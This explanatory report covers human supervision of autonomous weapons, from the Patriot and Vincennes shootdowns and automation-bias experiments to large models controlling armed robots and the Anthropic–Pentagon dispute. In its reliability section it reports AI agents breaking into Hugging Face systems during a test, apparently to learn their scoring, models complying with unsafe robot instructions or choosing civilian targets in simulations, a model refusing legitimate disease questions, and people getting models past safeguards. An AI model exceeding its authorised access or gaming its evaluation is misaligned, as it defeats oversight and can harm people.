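A person watching a screen still misses some of what the software misses. "The picture from above is never the whole picture," Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, said in Military Times' *The Pentagon wants ‘decision advantage.’ Is that enough?* (2026), and a remote operator often has only that picture. But people can also get information that isn't on the screen, such as the panicked radio call Ramos remembers after his men opened fire. A gun that fires on its own can't understand such a call and would keep treating the Rangers as targets until somebody switched it off.

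## Does a human supervisor prevent wrongful attacks?

A human supervisor sometimes prevents a wrongful attack, but much less reliably than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. The supervisor needs time to look, information that the software lacked or misjudged, and enough confidence to overrule it. In the best-documented failures, trained crews fired when they could have held fire. American Patriot crews trusted incorrect output from their software in 2003. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes misread largely accurate information from their ship's system.

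### How long a supervisor has

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 15 kilometres away. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds if it is closing at 300 metres a second, or in about 17 if it is closing at 900. The sailor who supervises the ship's defences gets only part of that time. Suppose the software takes four seconds to track and classify the missile, and the ship has to fire before the missile comes within 6 kilometres. The sailor then has 26 seconds to decide about the slower missile and six for the faster one.

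The supervisor can press a key in less than a second, but first she has to notice the alert, find the object on her screen and compare it with what she knows about aircraft in the area. She might manage one radio call in 26 seconds, but in six she can only accept the software's classification or reject it on a hunch. Her more useful decisions come earlier, when she or her captain chooses whether to switch on automatic fire, in which directions and for how long.

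People on foot approach slowly enough to give a supervisor minutes, rather than seconds, to act. If a guard has only a ten-second countdown in which to stop a perimeter gun from firing, the gun's owners chose that limit.

### One supervisor, ten robots

A supervisor may not have time to check every target properly when there are many. Suppose one operator supervises ten armed robots, each robot sends her 12 possible targets an hour to check, and a proper check takes 45 seconds. She would need 90 minutes every hour to check all 120.

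Six robots would need 54 minutes, which fits into an hour, but the requests won't arrive one at a time at convenient intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes s seconds to check, the average wait before she starts on a request is

W = ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of her time that the requests take up.

| Robots | Attention needed per hour | Average wait before she looks |
|---|---|---|
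| 2 | 18 minutes | About 10 seconds |
| 4 | 36 minutes | About 34 seconds |
| 6 | 54 minutes | More than 3 minutes |
| 10 | 90 minutes | Keeps growing |

After three minutes, the man on the screen may have gone indoors, or somebody else may be standing where he was.

With ten robots, the operator can properly check 80 of the 120 requests an hour. If the robots need approval for each shot, they hold fire on the other 40, and some real targets escape. If they fire unless stopped, they carry out 40 unchecked attacks an hour. In the village from the earlier example, where about half of the people the software flagged were civilians, about 20 of those attacks would be on civilians.

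She could also spend only 30 seconds on each request. She would get through all 120 without a pause, but she would probably drop the slowest checks, such as looking at who else is in the street. Or she could check only the requests that the software scored low. If it gives the farmer with the hoe a score of 0.99, she will skip his case.

Supervisors can also lose vigilance during quiet shifts. After the Patriot shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane of the US Army asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Drawing on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with army air defences, Hawley (*Patriot Wars*, 2017) thinks it unrealistic to expect lasting vigilance from people who monitor a machine that nearly always works. They are also slower to notice a fault and take over than people who have been doing the work themselves.

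### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley's early studies advised against engaging aircraft in automatic mode, and the army at first told units not to use the mode at all.

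Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct every step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the war left the army overconfident. It then cut training and staffed its batteries with less experienced crews, although he had warned in a 1992 paper about the risks of relying on automation in air defence.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software had matched the landing jet's flight to a target profile for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The profile covered many models from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

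MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot crews see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. That night, the icon showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew had one electronic check, an encrypted signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely because its transponder had lost power, a fault that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The battery couldn't use the simpler, unencrypted signal because it didn't have the codes loaded.

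The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relayed messages by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", concentrating on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The crew fired, as their rules allowed. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

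A more alert supervisor could have done little about most of these problems. Nobody at the console could repair the transponder, load the codes or narrow the target profile in a minute. The crew could only have held fire, risking their lives on the belief that the software was wrong when everything they could see indicated that it was right.

The American investigation put more weight on the British jet's failed transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence. The longer British list of causes is more useful because transponders sometimes fail, and a weapon that operates among friendly aircraft shouldn't depend on every transponder working.

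After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until somebody made it ready. On 2 April, the batteries reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the officer directing them ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted them to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The attack killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of an American F/A-18.

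Accounts of the software's error differ. Hawley writes that interference created a false missile track on the radar, and that when the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the missile, it found the jet. Central Command concluded that two batteries had misidentified the jet as a missile. It also found that soldiers had broken the procedures for readying launchers, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC report. In both accounts, the officer was responding to a missile that didn't exist. An army board wanted to reprimand him for not aborting the interceptor in flight, but Hawley rejected that criticism as hindsight.

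The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, nevertheless judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. It also shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000. However, two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. An operator deciding whether to approve the next shot needs this percentage much more than the rate per flight, although 11 cases are too few to estimate it precisely.

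The panel described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack better than a sky with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control. An army briefing had already urged crews to run the system manually and to avoid "autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Here "autonomous" probably refers to batteries cut off from their headquarters, like the one that attacked the Tornado, and not to the software.

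Hawley is less confident that more supervision would solve the problem. The army added checks before launches and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But in 2017 he reported that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events didn't follow the script. He blamed short training and postings that ended before crews became proficient. He would still keep automatic mode for defending against large missile attacks.

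### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board (Los Angeles Times, *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*). The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately.

The Vincennes shot down the airliner seven minutes after it took off. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and turning hard to keep its one working gun aimed at them. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. It flew towards the ship and didn't answer warnings.

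A sailor picked up a transponder signal of a type that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The signal may have come from a different aircraft, because the sailor had pointed his equipment at the airfield and it kept receiving signals from there until somebody moved it by hand. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else in the control room challenged the identification.

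Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after learning of the aircraft. He received its correct altitude until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a sailor began to report that it was descending, and three others supported him, though perhaps not independently. The aircraft was actually climbing and had passed 13,000 feet when Rogers fired, 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The crew had also concluded that it was flying as fast as a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

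Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and doubted that the false report of a descent had been decisive. He pointed out that an unidentified aircraft could also attack the ship from 13,000 feet. This is a fair point about the captain's position, but Crowe was not a neutral judge, because he had initially announced that the plane was diving outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how the investigators contradicted him on both points.

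Aegis's main display didn't show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Showing this could have made the mistake less likely, and Crowe recommended adding it. This doesn't mean the ship should have fired automatically. Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft, so if its programmers had set it to treat as hostile any unidentified aircraft that approached and didn't respond to warnings, it would have shot down the airliner too.

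Similar errors still happen. In December 2024, the USS Gettysburg, another cruiser with Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. A second missile narrowly missed another American jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that a data link had been down for about three hours that evening and that commanders had reassigned jets to air defence at short notice. The navy blamed poor training between the ship and the rest of its group, and sailors who didn't back one another up forcefully enough. Crew members ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

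### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Accident inquiries can't measure how common it is, because officials rarely investigate attacks that a supervisor stopped. Experiments can at least test whether a machine's advice changes people's decisions.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two such experiments for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), with more than 500 volunteers in total. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a series of pictures, each for less than a second, with symbols that marked some as enemies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it showed an enemy and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer.

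When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision most of the time, and about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. To see why, suppose a participant is right 70 percent of the time and gives way in 60 percent of disagreements, whether or not she was right. On the disputed pictures, she keeps a right answer 28 percent of the time and corrects a wrong one 18 percent of the time, so she ends up right 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

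The researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of drone strikes, so that they would take the task seriously. But the participants had good reason to doubt their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second, and they didn't know that the robot's advice was worthless. Listening to a second opinion is reasonable if it is usually good, but the experiment shows how much harm this habit does when the opinion is bad.

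*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI, described as more or less competent, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected people's answers.

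If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make them rely on it more than they should. The study is only weak evidence for this, because it compared people who already differed in their knowledge rather than training anyone.

Both experiments are good evidence that advice alone can change a simulated decision about whether to attack, because the researchers controlled who received which advice. They can't show how often a trained crew would change its decision, because the volunteers lost nothing by being wrong, answered to no officer, and lacked a crew's months of experience with the machine. It is unclear whether real crews would do better. The Patriot crews had far more training than the volunteers, but that training had taught them to trust the system.

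Experiments on serving soldiers are scarcer. In much of the research, such as Paul Lushenko's surveys of American officers, researchers ask soldiers which AI systems they would trust but don't observe what the soldiers do when a system is wrong. The army tests that Hawley describes come closer to observing this because they involve real crews, but he gives no error rates.

These results complicate the common compromise, favored by the former Ranger platoon leader Ramos, of letting software inform a decision to kill but never make it. Holbrook's volunteers also had the final decision, but they usually changed their minds when the robot disagreed.

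### Calibrated trust

Telling supervisors to distrust the machine could lead to the opposite error, since a crew that questions every alarm may let real missiles through. To avoid both errors, supervisors have to trust the machine as much as its accuracy warrants, and adjust that trust whenever conditions change. In the earlier example, about 98 percent of the people the classifier flagged at the front were combatants, compared with 49 percent in the village. An operator who has learned at the front to approve almost every request will approve many attacks on people who are not combatants when her unit moves to the village, even though the software is the same.

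Hawley's first condition for using highly automated weapons is that crews accept that the machine can fail, and learn by experience when to trust it and when to look more closely. But this is hard to learn in combat. An operator who stops an attack seldom finds out whether the man was a fighter, and one who approves an attack may learn only that the drone hit him. Real attacks may also be rare. About 60 Patriot batteries had only nine missile engagements between them in the 2003 war, so most crews could learn little from their own shots.

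Training can supply the missing cases. Airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images their screeners watch, then tell the screeners whether they missed one. An army could insert false alarms in the same way. If one alarm in five is false during training, the operator has a reason to examine each one, instead of learning to press the button every time because every alarm is real. The army would need to run these drills on a simulator, or be certain that a trainee's mistake couldn't fire a live weapon.

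Reliability is also only part of what people mean by trust. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) uses research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people's words for trust fall into two broad groups, those about performance, such as "reliable" and "capable", and those about morality, such as "sincere" and "ethical". Wood argues that the two can conflict. A drone that breaks off attacks when civilians are nearby is more restrained and therefore less reliable at destroying targets. Soldiers fighting another army may trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would reject.

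A supervisor needs to know which tasks the machine performs reliably. If the manufacturer tells her that it hits 95 percent of the vehicles it aims at, she still doesn't know whether it can detect a family standing beside one.

### What should count as human control?

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force, where a machine kills without a human decision, had the least support in every country. The survey measured public support, so it can't show whether a human supervisor makes attacks any safer, which depends on what the supervisor has to be able to do.

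Many governments and campaigners call for "meaningful human control". The term's meaning is disputed, but Jungherr and colleagues draw four requirements from earlier research. The supervisor must understand how the machine is behaving, monitor it as it acts, be able to intervene if it makes a mistake, and be accountable for the result.

By that standard, the operator with ten robots doesn't have meaningful control, because she can check only 80 of the 120 requests that arrive each hour. With six robots she can check them all, but often too late to step in. With four, she has time to check every request and starts each check after about half a minute. Requiring meaningful human control can therefore set a definite limit on the number of robots, but only if whoever writes the rule specifies how long a proper check takes and how quickly the operator must respond.

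Without such numbers, the requirement may accomplish little. American air defences operated for about 20 years under a rule of "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. He found that the rule had little effect on how the army designed or used these systems. Officials considered it met even if there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

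The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control". A commander might meet this requirement by choosing the area, hours and target profile before sending out the ten robots, in which case nobody has to check all 120 requests. That might be acceptable for robots that attack warships in an empty sea but not for robots in a village. A fixed limit on robots per operator would ignore this difference. The weakness of "appropriate" is that an army short of operators could also decide that giving an operator 90 minutes of work per hour is appropriate.

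The United Nations' group of experts on autonomous weapons has moved towards the American wording. It now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). They argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and leads to micromanagement. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, based on mission command. Under mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army, a commander states an operation's purpose, acceptable risk and limits, and trusts subordinates to decide how to carry it out.

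Letting the robots decide clear cases themselves would solve the operator's workload problem. If each robot refers only two doubtful cases an hour to her, the ten robots need 15 minutes of her time each hour instead of 90. But the software then decides the other 100 cases, and also decides which cases are clear. If it is overconfident about the farmer with the hoe, she never sees his case.

Mission command works among soldiers because a good subordinate understands what the commander wants and can recognise when an order no longer serves its purpose. Hepworth and colleagues are mixed on whether machines can meet several of its principles. Mission command suits a supply robot that can take another road if a bridge is down, but it is much harder to justify for a robot that must detect that the men it was sent to attack are trying to surrender.

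Wood proposes that soldiers initially treat autonomous and opaque systems somewhat like dogs, and see themselves as the handlers. A handler knows what the animal can do, trains with it and remains answerable for what it does. Wood accepts that the comparison is imperfect and sees it as a first step towards working with such machines as collaborators. The model emphasises long experience with a particular machine, which the Patriot crews lacked.

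The dog-handler model is a poor fit for an operator with ten robots. A dog handler usually works with one dog, close enough to see what it sees and call it back. The operator has ten machines, possibly miles away, and too little time to answer their requests. If they run identical software, her experience with one will help her understand the others. But an engineer can replace that software overnight, and all ten may then make mistakes she has never seen.

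## Can large AI models be trusted to control weapons?

Current evidence doesn't justify letting a large AI model decide by itself to fire at people. These models can take in much more of a scene than a narrow target recogniser, but they respond more slowly, and nobody can list in advance everything they might do. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons because it considered them too unreliable. The Pentagon objected that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations its software may support. Both could be right, since a model can be unfit to fire a weapon even if its maker shouldn't make that judgement for the military.

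### From an instruction to a shot

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce text. A vision-language model also accepts images. Engineers connect such a model to a robot by giving the model a list of functions it may call, such as driving to a point or turning the camera. The model writes the name of a function and the necessary details, and ordinary software carries out the call.

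Suppose an army connects a model to an armed robot guarding a fuel depot, and a sergeant types, "Keep everyone out until six, but let the farmers use the track."

1. The robot's software sends the model this instruction, the latest camera image and the list of functions.
2. The model writes a plan, perhaps to watch the track and challenge anyone who leaves it.
3. A man steps off the track. The model calls one function to zoom in on him and another to order him, through a loudspeaker, to stop.
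4. The software carries out both calls and returns a new image and whatever the microphone picked up.
5. The model revises its plan and calls another function. If the list includes "fire", that call can kill him.

Researchers already use large AI models to control unarmed robots. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave leading models camera views and functions for moving robot arms, then had them stack bowls, store an object in a safe, sort objects and cap a pen. Vision-language-action models instead produce the robot's movements directly. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) warns that an unsupervised robot of this kind can injure people, for example by handling disaster victims clumsily during a rescue.

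A large model could avoid some mistakes that a narrow recogniser can't. It may recognise a hoe even if nobody included hoes in a target profile. It might read the cardboard sign that the Russian soldiers held up to surrender, or interpret a panicked radio call like the one Ramos remembers from Khowst. It can also follow an exception for farmers that the sergeant thought of that evening. But it may still misjudge any of these in surroundings unlike its training data.

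The disadvantage is that the model is slow. Suppose it takes three seconds per call and makes four calls before deciding whether to fire. That 12-second delay may be acceptable at a depot, where a man running at five metres a second would cover 60 metres, but a missile flying at 900 metres a second would cover almost 11 kilometres in the same time.

| | Narrow target recogniser | Large model |
|---|---|---|
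| Input | Sensor readings | Images, sound, written orders, earlier events |
| Output | A label and a score | Plans, speech and function calls |
| Use of context | Only what its engineers built in | Broad, but uneven |
| Response | Often a fraction of a second | Often seconds |
| What testers can list | Its classes and its threshold | The functions, but not the sequences of calls |

The last row describes the most serious difficulty. A model that chooses among ten functions twenty times in a row can produce 10²⁰ different sequences of calls, not counting the places it could drive to or the ways a sergeant could word an order. Most are harmless or absurd, but testers can't try them all to find the dangerous ones.

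Engineers can reduce the danger by leaving "fire" off the list of commands the model can call, or by having ordinary software block that command until a guard approves it. The robot is then semi-autonomous. But the guard may rely on the model's description of the scene. If that description is falsely "armed man approaching, ignored two warnings", automation bias makes the guard likely to approve the shot.

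### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all of them except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

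Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an Anthropic official's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

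Two days later Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused. He wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also argued that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not match the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He supported the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine and left open the later use of fully autonomous ones, which he thought might "prove critical" to national defence. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI systems more reliable.

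The Pentagon denied wanting to use AI in the ways Anthropic refused to allow. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the Pentagon's final contract language would have let it disregard the safeguards at will. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, suggested that the dispute might depend on what each side meant by "autonomous". An officer who switches on a gun and leaves it to choose its targets is involved in the attack, so the Pentagon could have used Claude in a weapon that Anthropic considered fully autonomous without contradicting Parnell's statement.

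On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

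### Michael's case for "all lawful uses"

Michael gave his side soon afterwards in a podcast, which SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* summarises. He had asked Anthropic to imagine a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond. He argued that an operator might be unable to identify it by eye, and that intercepting it automatically in space would endanger few people. He also gave the example of a laser that shoots down drones while the soldiers on a base sleep. He said that Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but that he couldn't predict every use the military would need for the next 20 years.

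These examples make a good case for autonomous air defence, but a much weaker one for putting a large language model in control of it. The Phalanx has guarded ships for decades with narrow software, which is faster and easier to test than a language model. A language model could be more useful for allocating interceptors among many threats or coordinating a swarm of drones, and Michael said he needed a partner for autonomous systems that didn't exist yet. His objection to case-by-case exceptions is also reasonable, because no commander would want to ask a company's permission during an attack. Michael told the court that Anthropic had proposed such an arrangement at a meeting in December 2025. Anthropic disputes parts of his account, and the court found no evidence that the company had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy.

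A use can be lawful even if the model isn't reliable enough for it. Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude and where Claude tended to fail, while the Pentagon knew far more about the operations it had in mind. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also tested each new model before approving it, so the government didn't have to rely on Anthropic's claims about its quality. If both sides had trusted those tests, they could have written a contract that allowed each use once the model passed a test for it. Amodei's offer of joint research was a step toward such a contract, but the Pentagon did not accept it.

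Michael said that Anthropic's rivals Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told his staff that he would seek the same two limits as Anthropic, and the deal his company announced barred using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Amodei dismissed the agreed safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was criticising a competitor hours after the Pentagon had cut off his own company. Nolan reports that more than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The letter shows that people who build these models share the concern, but it doesn't measure how often the models fail.

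### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two laws to exclude it. It won one case and lost the other.

| | District court, California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
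| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation blocked | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. It also dropped its argument that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the military was running it. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

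The appeals court in Washington gave that uncertainty more weight. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. It feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable. The evidence of refusals was thin, though. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had used the commercial version of Claude, not the one Anthropic made for national security work. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with how the company fixed the problem.

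The ruling against Anthropic rests partly on a concern that Amodei had also raised, that the model is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and a second judge called it "a fundamental black box". In the terms of the firing rule, Amodei stressed the harm of a wrongful attack, fearing that the model would kill the wrong person, while the Pentagon stressed the harm of a missed target, fearing that the model would refuse to help at a critical moment.

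On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts under the second law. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 deals separately with suppliers that restrict government use.

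Michael still holds his position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November he told CNBC the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" and complained that Anthropic barred "battlefield management" and "weapons development". Those restrictions are broader than the two in the court record. Neither court had to decide whether a large model is reliable enough to fire a weapon.

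### How reliable are the models?

Anthropic told the California court that language models, including its own, can respond in ways that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little or no supervision. The government did not dispute this. That supports Amodei's general point, but it doesn't show how often the models fail, and there is little public evidence about weapons.

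*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), the closest test, examined how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets when acting as opposing sides in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three models chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates of 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Rates this high would rule out any weapon. But the models were playing commanders rather than controlling robots, nobody had adapted them for military work, and developers have released several generations of models since. The results justify distrust of an off-the-shelf model, but they are a poor estimate of how a 2026 model would behave after an army had trained and tested it.

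*Inspect Robots* tests newer models on real physical tasks, but none of the tasks involve weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 5. Amodei's claim was about the models of February 2026, and progress this fast could make it out of date.

The safety results were less encouraging. The researchers gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google four unsafe instructions, some of which could have started a fire with people in the room. The models refused at least one instruction more often, but no model refused any of the others more than 5 percent of the time. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A robot that carries out nearly every dangerous instruction doesn't offer that protection, although a commander might welcome its obedience,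 given the Pentagon's fear of refusals. Developers may have trained their models to recognise harmful requests for text better than harmful movements of a robot arm. That would explain why one version of Claude refused legitimate questions about disease while later versions accepted dangerous physical tasks.

Older research suggests that a robot may also treat some people worse than others. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested language models on tasks such as rescue, help at home and deciding how close a robot should come to a person. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a robot's software identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of others. An armed robot with that fault could overlook Black bystanders when checking whether a shot was safe. Newer models may do better, but an average error rate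 would hide differences between groups, so an army would need a separate error rate for each group living where the robot will operate.

Most evidence about whether models stay within their authorised limits comes from software tasks. In July 2026, according to SecurityWeek, OpenAI said that its agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to find out how the test would score them.

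A robot guarding a depot has far fewer ways to exceed its orders than an agent with access to computer networks, so we can't infer from the incident how often the robot would fire without permission. But in both cases, telling a model the limits of its authority may not keep it within them. If the sergeant's robot must never fire towards the village, a mechanical stop on the gun mount is safer than a written instruction. People have also repeatedly got language models to ignore their safeguards, and an enemy facing an armed robot would have a strong reason to try.

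Together, the studies support Anthropic's refusal where the targets are people, though none measures an armed robot's error rate. They are barely relevant to Michael's missile in space, where the worst outcome is usually a miss and narrow software is probably the better choice.

A large model might still make an armed robot safer if it could only block shots. In the village from the earlier example, a narrow recogniser flagged 19 combatants and about 20 civilians. Suppose a large model then checked each target and blocked 80 percent of the shots at civilians, but also 10 percent of those at combatants. About 17 combatants and four civilians would remain, so roughly one shot in five would be at a civilian. That is much better than one in two, but still far too many for a gun that fires on its own. The Pentagon's worry also applies here, since a model that wrongly blocks shots during an attack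 can get soldiers killed, and a commander might switch it off when the villagers most need its protection.

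## How much testing would justify trust?

Testers need about 30,000 trials without a wrongful shot to show with 95 percent confidence that an armed robot wrongly fires in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. The trials must take place in conditions like those where an army will use the robot. No army has published such a record for a weapon that selects human targets. Tests can support more modest claims, and engineers can limit the damage from errors that the tests miss. Both take time, but since 2025 the United States has made cuts to the office that oversees its weapons testing and pressed officials to approve some weapons faster.

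### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers unload the perimeter gun, send harmless people past it 300 times and find that it never tries to fire. The gun's true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

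(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1 percent. The gun may be much better than that, but 300 trials can't show it. If it fails even once, testers need over half as many trials again to support the same claim.

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
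|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | About 470 |
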